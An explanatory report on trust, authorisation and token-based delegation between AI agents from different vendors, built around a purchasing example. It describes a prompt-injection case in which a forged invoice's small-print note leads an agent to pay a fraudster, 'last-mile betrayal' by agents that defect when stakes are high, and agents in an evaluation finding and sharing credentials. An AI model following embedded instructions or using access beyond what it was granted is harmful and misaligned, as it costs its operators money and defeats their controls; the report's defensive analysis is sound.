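# Trust and delegation between AI agents from different vendors and versions

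## Systems built from several vendors' agents and models

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, usually through tools such as a search function, a database or a payment service. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. Many companies buy the parts of an agent rather than build them. They rent a model from one organisation, pay another to run it, connect tools from a third, and exchange messages with agents that belong to their customers or suppliers. Each separately supplied part is a component, and the organisation that supplies it and can change it is its vendor. Whoever assembles the system must decide what each component may do and make sure that decision stays sound as vendors change what they supply.

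Systems of this kind are new. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They found that in mid-2026 organisations each ran several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Ready-made agents from specialist suppliers were already changing what companies built and what they bought. The study consulted only a selection of firms, so its findings can't be used to estimate percentages.

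### A purchasing system

Take a company, the buyer, that automates its small purchases. Its system has four components from outside.

| Component | What it does | Outside organisation that can change it | What the buyer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Compares offers and places orders of up to €2,000 each | Vendor A, which trained the model and runs it | Instructions, memory and rules |
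| Document-reading agent | Extracts prices, dates and bank details from quotations and invoices | Host B, which runs an open-weight model | Instructions, memory and rules |
| Sales agent | Quotes prices, answers questions, accepts orders | Supplier C | Nothing |
| Payment tool | Transfers money on the coordinating agent's instruction | Company D | The spending limit, and who may give instructions |

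In an ordinary order, a technician asks for forty air filters. The document-reading agent takes the price from C's latest quotation, the coordinating agent settles the delivery date with C's sales agent, and the payment tool sends €1,640. No employee looks at the order, because it is below €2,000.

Vendor A both trained its model and runs it. The document-reading agent uses an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. Another laboratory trained that model, and B is only the host, which runs the model and answers requests to it. B can alter the copy on its machines, but the laboratory cannot, so B is the vendor the buyer needs to monitor.

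### What an agent consists of

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a triple, A = (M, Σ, P). M is the language model. Σ is the external state, which consists of the role description, memories and standing rules that an operator loads onto the model. P is the interaction protocol, by which they mean the task specification and prompt format, not a network protocol.

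M, Σ and P can each have a different owner. In the coordinating agent, the model M belongs to vendor A. The buyer wrote Σ, which includes a rule to obtain two quotations and a note that C delivered late in February. P, the template that turns a technician's request into a prompt, may have come with a consultancy's software package. Supplier C holds Σ and P for its own sales agent, but that agent's model may well also belong to A. Reid and colleagues expect firms that deal with each other to use the same commercial models. The buyer cannot observe which model C's agent uses unless an agreement obliges C to disclose it.

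The triple leaves some things out. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats identity, memory and code as persistent, and the model, host and harness (the software that executes the model's proposed actions and returns the results) as replaceable. This longer list is a useful reminder to buyers that someone can replace the host or harness without changing the model.

Buyers also need to be careful with model names. Suppose vendor A sells its model as both "A-large-2026-03-10" and "A-large". The first name refers to a snapshot, a dated release meant to stay fixed. The second is an alias, which A can point at a different snapshot at any time. A buyer that calls "A-large" in March and again in September may reach two different models without changing its configuration. Many buyers will want this, because they get improvements without doing any work.

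### Who is asking, what it may do, and who answers for it

When the coordinating agent tells the payment tool to send €1,640, D's software must first check that the instruction comes from the buyer's coordinating agent, which is authentication. It must then check that this agent may pay this sum, which is authorisation. The proof usually travels as a token, a short signed record that a service checks before it allows an action. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction and add auditability, meaning that all parties can check that claims and credentials remain unaltered.

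Accountability requires some person or organisation to answer for the outcome, and even a perfect log of a bad payment may leave open who bears the loss. Shared credentials also make it harder to tell who acted. If the buyer lets the coordinating agent use an employee's own login, D's records will show that the employee paid. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026 from the US standards institute, calls this a common pattern and recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. Separate credentials help but do not solve the whole problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, describes several agents that approve a payment together, each within a narrow remit. When the payment is wrong, fragmented logs make it hard to determine which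 component or design choice caused the error.

Authorisation also depends on where a limit is enforced. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight. The user could put card details in the prompt and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but the limit would then depend entirely on the model's reliability. Or the booking service could store the card and enforce a spending limit itself. In the purchasing system, the €2,000 limit is therefore a setting in D's payment tool. The coordinating agent's instructions also mention the limit, but only the setting still applies when the model makes a mistake.

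### Trust, reputation and authority

"The buyer trusts the coordinating agent" could mean that the buyer thinks the agent is reliable, that the agent has a good reputation, or that the agent holds the company's money, so each meaning needs its own word.

Trust here means a delegator's own estimate of how a delegatee will perform one task. The delegator hands over the task with some authority, and the delegatee receives it. The estimate can be too high or too low, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "trust calibration" to mean matching it to what the delegatee can really do. Reputation is a public record of past conduct that many parties can consult. Authority is a permission that someone has granted and a service enforces, and it stays in force whether or not anyone still thinks it wise.

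An agent can have trust, reputation or authority without the other two. The buyer trusts its document-reading agent to read invoices because it has extracted the right total from a thousand of them. That agent has no public record and no authority to spend money, and its accuracy with invoices is no reason to give it that authority. Supplier C's sales agent has an excellent rating on a trade marketplace for prompt delivery. The buyer still puts little trust in its advice on whether a cheaper filter fits the machine, because the rating doesn't cover technical advice and C profits from the sale. Authority without trust is perhaps the most common case and the easiest to overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at the first deployment.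 After a year or two, the agent can still approve payments, though nobody may have any particular opinion of it.

Agents can also earn a good reputation through low-stakes dealings. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent behaves well over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. Thirty punctual deliveries of filters are weak evidence of what an agent will do with a large deposit. An agent with a bad record may also return under a new name, so a reputation system works only where identities persist.

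### The confused deputy

Even if the buyer has set up separate credentials, put a limit in the payment tool and made sensible estimates of each component, a component can still use its real permissions for the wrong party. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file in that directory as the file for debugging output. The user had no permission to modify the billing file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file. More generally, a user who lacks a privilege sends a request to a deputy that holds it, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. This can happen without malice, for example when the user makes a typing mistake.

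In the purchasing system, a fraudster emails the buyer an invoice that looks like one of C's. It includes a note in small print, addressed to automated systems, with a new bank account and a request for immediate payment of €1,900. The document-reading agent, whose only job is to extract the contents, includes the note in its summary. The coordinating agent, which uses that agent's output every day, treats the note as part of the job and instructs the payment tool. D's software finds a valid credential and a sum below €2,000, and pays. Nobody stole a password, and every check that D ran gave the correct answer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the situation this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

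*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar path with one more fault. A user authorises an agent to summarise invoices, and that agent passes an embedded request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The paper also describes how agents differ from the old compiler. An agent's decision is probabilistic and depends on the wording of its input, so a forged invoice that fails once may succeed later. Authority is spread over people, operators, agents and services. The harmful request arrives as content inside a document or email, whereas a conventional program would have received an explicit command that a rule could inspect.

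These cases are constructed, but similar attempts do occur in practice. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam that counted 506 planted instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That figure does not measure how many agents followed the instructions. The buyer's limit caps the loss on any one order but does not prevent losses from ten forged invoices of €1,900 each.

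### Permission for a name, evidence about a version

The buyer granted the €2,000 limit after a test in March. It replayed 300 past orders through the coordinating agent, which then ran on A's snapshot of 10 March, and the purchasing manager was satisfied with the agent's choices. D then recorded the permission against the agent's name. In September A points the alias "A-large" at a newer snapshot. The agent keeps its name, credential, instructions, memory and limit, but the 300 replays tested only the earlier snapshot, which it no longer uses.

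Every later step is difficult because permissions attach to a name, while the evidence of reliability comes from a version, and the version behind the name can change. Authentication does not solve this, since a credential shows which account is asking but not how the model behind it behaves. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for whether an agent stays true to its declared character, explicitly distinguishes this behavioural sense of identity from the cryptographic one.

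Kang and colleagues tested whether external state carries an agent's behaviour from one model to another. They loaded the same role description and memories onto three open-weight models, gave each model workplace decisions from twelve regulated fields, and then pressured it to break the rules. The models made the compliant choice in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of runs. The most compliant model differed from the other two by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points, which was more than the difference between repeated runs of the same model. The gap between the other two was not. The external state raised compliance by 5.8 percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other two. In every run the model first professed a strong commitment to the rules, so asking the agents would not have revealed these differences.

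The gaps are small, and the confidence interval for one of them only just excludes zero, with no correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment also deliberately swapped models from different developers, which is a bigger change than a vendor's own update. For evidence on updates, Kang and colleagues cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found substantial changes in behaviour between successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So an identical external state does not guarantee identical behaviour, but how often a new snapshot would matter to a purchasing agent is a separate question. The new snapshot may well be better at the job, but the buyer won't know without testing it.

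The buyer is in a weaker position with supplier C because it sees no version name. C can replace its sales agent's model, memory and instructions in one evening, and the thirty punctual deliveries will still be credited to the same name the next morning.

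## Deciding how much authority to give a component

When a buyer decides how much authority to give a coordinating agent, starting with the possible damage is safer than starting with trust and granting more authority as the buyer's opinion of the agent improves. The buyer should first list the damage a wrong order could do and ask whether anyone could notice the mistake and undo it. It should then weigh what it knows about the agent, and only after that set a spending limit and decide how many orders someone should check. The buyer needs little evidence about the agent if the task can do little harm, but a dangerous task is still dangerous when the evidence is good.

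### What could go wrong, and who could put it right

In a delegation framework published in February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind list eleven characteristics of a task. Four of them bear most directly on authority. Criticality is how severe the consequences are if the task goes wrong. Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to validate the result, and reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. Contextuality is how much outside information the component needs and how sensitive that information is.

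Paying an invoice is nearly irreversible, since money sent to a fraudster's account rarely comes back, but it is easy to verify. A program can compare the amount and the account number with the order and the supplier file. This check makes up for much of the irreversibility, but only if it happens before D sends the money. Technical advice from C's sales agent is easier to reverse but harder to verify. The buyer can return a filter that doesn't fit, but it may take an engineer, or a month of use, to discover the problem.

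Contextuality is easy to forget because ignoring it causes no visible error. The coordinating agent needs only a quantity and a deadline to agree a delivery date with C. If its memory also holds a quotation from C's rival, it may reveal that price to C, and the buyer can't undo the disclosure.

When a result is impractical to verify, Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting the task until each piece has a result that someone can verify. For example, the answer to "Find the best supplier of filters" is hard to verify, but the buyer can split the task into collecting three offers, discarding those that miss the specification, and ranking the rest by price. A program can check each of these steps. The purchasing manager still has to judge whether a new supplier will be in business next year.

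Under the framework, how long a permission lasts also depends on the task. Routine tasks that are easy to undo can have standing permissions. For critical tasks, access should begin and end with the task, and a person should approve it where appropriate. The document-reading agent can have standing read access to the invoice folder, but no agent should have standing permission to change a supplier's bank details.

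Negotiation, contracts, verification and the delegator's own computation all cost money, and Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor" below which this overhead can exceed the value of the task. If a technician needs one €20 gasket from a shop they will never use again, an hour spent assessing the shop's sales agent costs more than the gasket, so they should buy it without the assessment.

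Tomašev and colleagues ran no experiments on their proposed framework, and they provide no evidence that firms that follow it lose less money. They also give few numbers. For example, they recommend capping the value of a low-trust agent's transactions, but each delegator has to work out the limit.

### What a clean record proves

The buyer's own trials are usually its most relevant evidence. Even if the coordinating agent made no serious mistake in the 300 orders that the buyer replayed in March, that would not show zero risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with this classic warning, from 1983.

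The calculation is short. If the agent fails on a share q of orders and the runs are independent, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − q)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 300 this gives 0.99%. The "rule of three", a shortcut from medical statistics, divides three by the number of clean runs and gives almost the same answer, 1%. A single mistake in the buyer's 300 runs would have raised its bound to about 1.6%. A tighter bound requires many more clean runs. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, applies the formula to false alarms and finds that a bound below 0.1% requires 2,995 clean cases.

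Ordinary error bars, which rest on the central limit theorem, don't help here because they shrink to zero width when an agent gets everything right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which these intervals failed to give correct coverage in small tests, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

A purchasing test can easily break the conditions that the bound depends on. The buyer has to choose the number of runs in advance, because the formula doesn't apply if it keeps testing until it likes the result. The runs must also be independent and resemble the work to come. If 200 of the 300 orders were for the same filter from C, the buyer has learned much less than it would have from 300 independent runs. And if none of the 300 included a forged invoice, the test gives no information about fraud.

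The formula also applies only to a fixed system. Strictly, the buyer's upper bound returns to 100% when A points its alias at the September snapshot. That is too pessimistic in practice, because the new snapshot probably resembles the old one, but this resemblance is an assumption.

### Reputation and how agents inflate it

The buyer can't replay old orders through C's sales agent, so it may turn to the agent's reputation. Tomašev and colleagues describe three ways to build a reputation. A tamper-proof ledger records the outcome of each task. In a web of trust, other parties issue signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. Behavioural scores rate how an agent works, including how clearly it reasons and whether it follows safety protocols.

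Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can inflate its record on a ledger by accepting only easy tasks. Suppose that C's agent gets 99.9% of 980 routine reorders right, but only 60% of 20 custom orders. Its overall score of 99.1% doesn't help a customer with a custom order. Credentials for particular skills are better, if the issuer tested hard cases and has no stake in the result. Behavioural scores have another weakness, because a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state. C may also not want to show that reasoning to a customer.

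Where anyone can post a rating, fraud is a bigger problem than easy tasks. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a public registry of agents on three blockchains, from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The registry lets reviewers rate agents they have never dealt with. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake identities. Removing the flagged ratings left 16% of rated agents on Ethereum with no valid feedback, and 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was less than six US cents. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single extreme rating could have reduced that average to zero.

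Under the ERC-8004 specification, users should choose which reviewers to count rather than average every rating. But the systems that would rate the reviewers don't exist yet. *Anduin* (2026) proposes computing reputation from payments that agents have already made, which makes it expensive to fake customers. Its score ranked a buyer's next provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a naive measure of usage. The score is good evidence of whom agents will pay next, but agents can also pay for poor work.

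Even an accurate rating protects a buyer only if the buyer uses it. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers, honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings and fraudulent sellers' ratings fell to 0.4–0.5, but the AI buyers did not use this difference systematically. When one fraudster controlled nine sellers, those nine took 10–17% of revenue. The experiment had only three runs per setting, but its lesson is easy to apply. A buyer that wants a minimum rating for new suppliers should enforce it in software, like the spending limit.

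### Evidence from vendors and evaluators

For components from A and B, the buyer can ask for more than ratings. Each kind of evidence leaves something out.

| Evidence | What the buyer can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Own trials | How one version handles the buyer's tasks | Rare failures, untested attacks, later versions |
| Vendor's system card | Which safety tests the vendor ran on a model, and with what results | Often the agent built on that model, and nearly always the buyer's tasks |
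| Independent evaluation | Results from a party that does not sell the component | The buyer's instructions, memory and tools |
| Certification | Whether the company follows certain procedures | Whether the agent does its job correctly |
| Liability terms | Who pays for a failure, and up to what sum | How often failures happen |

A system card is a document in which a vendor describes a model or product and its safety tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. Vendors disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. Vendors may have run tests they did not publish, so a large customer should ask. The published cards from the leading laboratories also concentrate on misuse, autonomy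 and catastrophic risks. These matter a great deal, but a buyer can learn little from such cards about ordinary errors such as misread invoices.

Certificates are more common, and only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on a company's controls over security and customer data. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how a company manages its AI systems. Both bear on whether host B will leak the buyer's invoices, but neither requires anyone to check that B's model can read them. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar gap at HubSpot, whose Breeze agents had certifications. HubSpot also said that an outside firm had done penetration testing, but it published neither the method nor the results.

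Independent evaluations are the best response to a vendor that relies on its reputation. Suppose A cites its record with earlier models and the September snapshot's higher benchmark scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. One of its measures is how consistently an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task. This is the average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the agent's success rate on each task.

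Two versions of a component could both succeed in 80% of runs over 100 tasks but differ in consistency. If the old version always succeeds on the same 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20, its consistency score is 1. If the new version succeeds four times out of five on every task, its score is 0.36. The buyer can use the old version by giving the 20 tasks it fails to an employee, but would have to check all of the new version's work. An average success rate or a vendor's general reputation does not show this difference.

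Liability terms shift losses without changing how often failures occur. If A agrees to refund up to €1,000 for a faulty order, a buyer who loses €5,000 and can prove that A's model was at fault still bears €4,000. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts. If C passes the delivery to a carrier's agent and that agent fails, the buyer claims from C, and C claims from the carrier, with signed reports as part of the evidence. They also suggest that a delegatee deposit money before starting work and forfeit it if it loses a dispute. A deposit is most useful with a small, unknown supplier, whose promise to pay might be worth little.

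### When a check pays for itself

Suppose that an order goes wrong with probability p, and that a wrong order costs the buyer L. A check costs c and catches a share d of the wrong orders in time. The buyer should check when

p · d · L > c

If the wrong filters in a €1,640 order would stop a machine for a day, L is €5,000, well above the price. With p = 2% and d = 0.8, a check that costs c = €3 saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × €5,000 = €80. For a €20 order with €20 at stake, the same check saves €0.32 and isn't worth doing. The check breaks even at a loss of €187.50. If it also delays correct orders, c should include the cost of those delays.

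The buyer should put this rule into software rather than leave it to the agent's judgement, since in one scenario of *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) six of seven models paid 0.30 for a test that cut the expected loss by only 0.046. The buyer should also use a separate p for each type of order, because an average of 2% is misleading for an invoice that names a new bank account.

A clean record does not remove the need to check expensive orders. After 300 clean replays, the failure rate could still be 1%, in which case checking the €5,000 order would save €40 on average. The buyer would need about 4,000 clean runs before the upper bound on the failure rate fell low enough that the €3 check cost more than it saved.

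The same reasoning helps to choose between checks. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, compare the extra cost of a stronger check with the product of the probability of an error, the loss it would cause and the gain in the catch rate. An engineer's review that catches 95% of wrong orders might cost €15, which is €12 more than the €3 check. If a wrong order would cause a €5,000 loss, the higher catch rate is worth €15, so the engineer's review is just worth the extra cost. If the loss would be €2,000, the higher catch rate is worth €6, and the cheaper check is the better choice.

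In Anand and Singh's model, a check catches only errors that come from an earlier step. Similarly, checking the document-reading agent's output doesn't help if the coordinating agent receives the right price and then orders the wrong quantity. Errors also accumulate along a chain of steps. If each step introduces an error 2% of the time and nobody checks, 5.9% of orders are wrong after three steps, and almost all are wrong after a very long chain. If a check at every step catches 80% of the inherited errors, the share of wrong orders levels off at about 2.5%.

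The catch rate is the hardest number to estimate, because a checker can share the fault it should catch. A second agent that uses the same faulty text extraction may misread the same digit on an invoice. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.05 for this reason, the check on the €5,000 order still passes the rule, since €5 is more than €3, but the average loss that gets past it rises from €20 to €95 per order. In the case Anand and Singh analyse, a buyer should use the cheap check while it thinks the shared tool is working properly, and switch to an independent check once it has enough doubt. If the independent check costs too much, the best choice can be not to check at all. These results come from a simplified model and synthetic data, so they don't show how often checkers fail together in practice.

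A buyer who never checks small orders won't notice if p rises. Random checks solve this at low cost because the number needed depends on the share of bad results and the desired confidence, not the total volume. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing companies that run models, relies on this. With p = 2% and d = 0.8, the buyer needs 186 random checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong order. At €3 each, they cost €558, whether the buyer places 2,000 orders or 200,000.

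*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that choose case by case whether to accept an AI decision or ask an expert. They keep the fraction of unaudited errors below a level the user sets, with no assumptions about the data. This guarantee covers the number of errors but not their cost, so a buyer would want to apply the algorithms separately to cheap and expensive orders.

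### Setting the limits

The checking rule works with averages, but a company also has to survive its worst month. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation system also fails to limit how much money a buyer puts at risk when it turns a score directly into a payment decision.

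The buyer can calculate its exposure from the limit on each order, the number of orders per day and the time until someone would notice a problem. The coordinating agent's limit is €2,000 per order. If D accepts ten orders a day and the accountant reconciles payments once a month, a faulty agent could spend €2,000 × 10 orders × 20 working days = €400,000. A daily limit of €4,000 and a weekly reconciliation reduce this to €20,000. The buyer should adjust these numbers until the exposure is a sum it could afford to lose.

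Other limits depend on the kind of damage each component could do. The document-reading agent only needs permission to read invoices. D's payment tool should pay only accounts in the supplier file, and an employee should confirm any new account by calling a number the buyer already had. This would have prevented payment of the forged €1,900 invoice. C's sales agent needs no permissions in the buyer's systems, and the buyer can refuse to pay large deposits based on the agent's promises.

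Tomašev and colleagues suggest that authority grow with reputation, so that agents with a good record work with little intervention. This is efficient, but it exposes the buyer to last-mile betrayal, in which an agent earns trust and then abuses it. The buyer can reduce this risk by testing the agent on larger orders before raising its spending limit. To raise the limit from €2,000 to €10,000, for example, it could test the agent on past orders of that size and then have an employee approve the first fifty real ones.

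Next to each limit, the buyer should record the snapshot, order types and date of the test that justified it. If the component no longer matches that record, the buyer should return to the limit it would give an untested component until it has new evidence.

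## Passing authority from one organisation's agent to another's

Suppose the buyer needs its forty filters tomorrow, and a carrier, company E, offers express delivery through a booking agent that can also collect payment. The coordinating agent now has to give E's agent a small part of its authority. When E's agent asks D's payment tool for money, D needs to know which agent is asking, whom it acts for, and how much of the original permission it received.

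This is a delegation chain, a series of handovers in which a delegatee passes part of a task to another agent. Chains should follow the rule of attenuation: each party may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. D will find this hard to check when the parties belong to different companies.

### Why an agent should not use a person's login

The quickest way to let an agent place orders is to give it the purchasing manager's password. The agent can then do everything the manager can, and D's log records every payment under the manager's name. If the manager can approve invoices of €50,000 and change suppliers' bank details, so can the agent, and so can a fraudster who misleads the agent with a forged invoice. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body,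 calls such an agent an over-privileged deputy. If E's agent also gets the password, the buyer can remove E's access only by changing the password, which locks out every other agent that uses the same login.

An API key, a fixed secret that a program sends with each request, is only slightly better. NIST warns that any program that obtains the key can use it, that these keys give broad access to a service, and that they are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents can find them there. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They found working credentials and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

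Many tokens have the same weakness, because anyone who copies them can use them. Proof of possession fixes this by having the agent sign each request with a private key that stays on its own machine, so a stolen token is useless without the key. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) requires proof of possession and recommends credentials that last hours or days rather than months. Proof of possession would not have stopped the forged €1,900 invoice, because the buyer's own agent would have signed the request.

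### How token exchange works

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program use someone's account at another service without knowing their password. Its method for handovers is token exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. An authorisation server, which issues a company's tokens, accepts an existing token and issues a new one for a different use. In the purchasing system, the exchange has four steps.

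1. An employee logs in to the buyer's authorisation server and approves the order. The server issues a token that identifies the employee.
2. The coordinating agent sends this token to the server as the "subject token". It adds an "actor token", which proves its own identity, and names D's payment tool as the service it wants to use.
3. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that this agent may act for this employee.
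4. The server issues a new token for D's payment tool, and the coordinating agent presents it to D with each payment instruction.

D never receives the employee's original token. It only has to recognise the server's signature and read the new token's fields. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the employee on whose behalf the agent acts, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent now using the token. A "may_act" field can name a party that may become the actor in a later exchange. If that field is absent, the server can still allow another handover under its own rules.

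RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the employee and D can't tell the agent from the employee. This brings back the shared-password problem, so the buyer should configure its server to name the agent in every token.

When the coordinating agent hands over to E's agent, E's agent becomes the current actor in "act", and the coordinating agent moves to a second "act" field nested inside the first. Each handover adds a layer, and the earliest agent is in the innermost one.

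Under RFC 8693, D must decide on access using only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The earlier actors in the nested fields are informational. If the third agent in a chain of six has a bad record, for example, D can't refuse a payment for that reason without breaking the standard. The authorisation server would have to apply such a rule before it issues the token. The nested fields also contain only the earlier agents' identities, not their spending limits or expiry times, so D can log all six names but has to rely on the server to have narrowed the authority correctly at every handover.

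### A chain from €2,000 to €500

At 10:00, an employee authorises the coordinating agent to spend €2,000 within 15 minutes. At 10:04, the coordinating agent asks the buyer's server for a token that lets E's agent spend €500 within 5 minutes. It sends its own token as the subject token and proof of the identity of E's agent as the actor token. E's agent receives only the new token.

The basic OAuth fields have no place for a sum of money. The buyer can put it in "authorization_details", a field from an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST describes as a response to permissions that were too coarse. The three tokens then look like this:

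| Field | Employee's token | Coordinating agent's token | E's agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person represented ("sub") | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| Current actor ("act") | None | Coordinating agent | E's agent |
| Earlier actor (nested "act") | None | None | Coordinating agent |
| Possible next actor ("may_act") | Coordinating agent | E's agent | None |
| Where it is valid ("aud") | Buyer's server | D's payment tool | D's payment tool |
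| Spending limit ("authorization_details") | €2,000 | €2,000 | €500 |
| Time of issue ("iat") | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:04 |
| Expiry ("exp") | 10:15 | 10:15 | 10:09 |

At 10:06, E's agent asks D to pay €480 for express delivery, and D pays. If it had asked for €620, D would have had to refuse, even though the employee had authorised €2,000 and the coordinating agent could have paid €620 itself. D would also have had to refuse a request for €480 at 10:10, a minute after the token expired.

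The buyer's server has to refuse some requests too. Suppose E's agent tries to exchange its token for one with an €800 limit, to pay a subcontractor. The server must compare the request with the existing €500 limit and reject it. If a configuration error lets the exchange through, D will pay, because the new token has a valid signature and an €800 limit, and nothing in it shows that the previous limit was €500.

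Attenuation also does not keep total spending within the original limit. The coordinating agent pays C €1,640 for the filters, and E's agent spends €480. Each payment is within the limit of its own token, but they total €2,120, €120 more than the employee authorised. To prevent this, D must keep a running total for the whole order, and both tokens need a common reference number. The buyer's server could add the number itself. Transaction Tokens, a specification that NIST mentions as still in development, would carry this kind of context along a chain.

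D also needs to check the employee. Reece argues that an action should go ahead only if the agent may perform that kind of action and the person it represents is entitled to it. The coordinating agent may order both filters and office furniture because it works for several departments, but a technician may order only filters. If D's software checks only the agent, a technician can use the agent to buy a desk.

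### What fails between companies

This chain worked because the buyer's server issued all three tokens, D had agreed to accept them, and the buyer had registered E's agent in advance. Reece finds that companies without such arrangements have no widely deployed mechanism that supports revocation and a joint audit and also lets one company check a chain of narrowed permissions without contacting the company where it started. His paper, an individual draft from August 2026 that the IETF has not endorsed, sets out requirements rather than a solution.

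If E's agent presents a token from a server that D has never dealt with, D needs that server's public key to check the signature. Companies could publish their keys where anyone can look them up, but a key published under the buyer's name might belong to a fraudster. Someone still has to confirm that the key belongs to the real company, for example by consulting a company register and phoning a known number. Reece accepts that no technical channel removes this step. D can check more thoroughly when the sums are large and reuse the result in later dealings with the same company.

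Longer chains make this harder. E's agent may hand the last few kilometres to a subcontractor's agent, which may use another agent. Often only the issuer's own rules prevent a later agent from receiving more authority than an earlier one, and D can't tell from the token whether the issuer followed them. Token exchange also doesn't guarantee that the person in "sub" stayed the same throughout. If an intermediary replaced the buyer's employee with an employee of another customer, that customer would pay for the buyer's freight.

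Revocation only works if D learns about it in time. Suppose the buyer revokes the token at 10:05, after discovering that an attacker controls E's agent. If D checked every payment with the buyer's server, it would learn of the revocation at once. But each payment would take longer, and D couldn't pay anyone while the server was down. The buyer would also learn when and where every agent in the chain used its authority, which E may prefer to keep private. D could instead store a signed list of revoked tokens and update it regularly. Reece would require D to refuse payments when its copy of the list is older than a set limit. With a limit of two minutes, D might pay the attacker until 10:07. With a limit of an hour, the list might not help, because the token expires at 10:09 anyway.

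When a dispute arises, no single company has a complete record. The buyer's log shows the handover, E's log shows what its agent did, and D's log shows the payment. Reece wants each company to protect its log against undetected changes, and the logs to fit together into one account. The reference number that D uses for the running total would also help with this.

A requirement for human approval can also get lost as authority passes between agents. The buyer requires an employee to confirm any payment to a new bank account, but a subcontractor's agent may never receive that rule. Reece would write the requirement into the permission, so that later agents could make it stricter but not remove it. The approval would cover one exact payment, including the sum and the payee, and D could accept it only once. An employee's approval of €1,640 for C could not then be used for a second payment of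 €1,640 or for a payment to a different account. A refused attempt would not use up the approval.

People who see too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them, a risk NIST calls consent fatigue. NIST compares it to attacks that send login notifications until the victim accepts one. The buyer should therefore ask for approval only where a mistake would be serious.

### Four ways to check a handover

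Under federated identity, companies agree in advance to accept each other's identities and tokens. King and colleagues describe an agent gateway that handles traffic between companies. The coordinating agent would send the gateway its token and the purpose of the request, and the gateway would exchange the token for one that is valid at E and has narrower permissions. The gateway and E would both check for revocation, and the system would record the transaction. Their paper is also an individual draft, but most of what the design needs, including token exchange, already exists.

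Federation is probably the best choice for a buyer with ten regular suppliers. It suits an open market less well, because 1,000 companies that all wanted to deal with one another would need 499,500 separate agreements (1,000 × 999 / 2). They could avoid this by joining one large federation, but they would all have to accept its rules.

A verifiable credential is a signed statement about its holder that anyone with the issuer's public key can check. A chamber of commerce could issue one to confirm that the booking agent belongs to company E, and D could check it without contacting the chamber. If D has reason to rely on the chamber, the credential helps D connect a key to a real company, but it doesn't show that the buyer gave E's agent €500 to spend.

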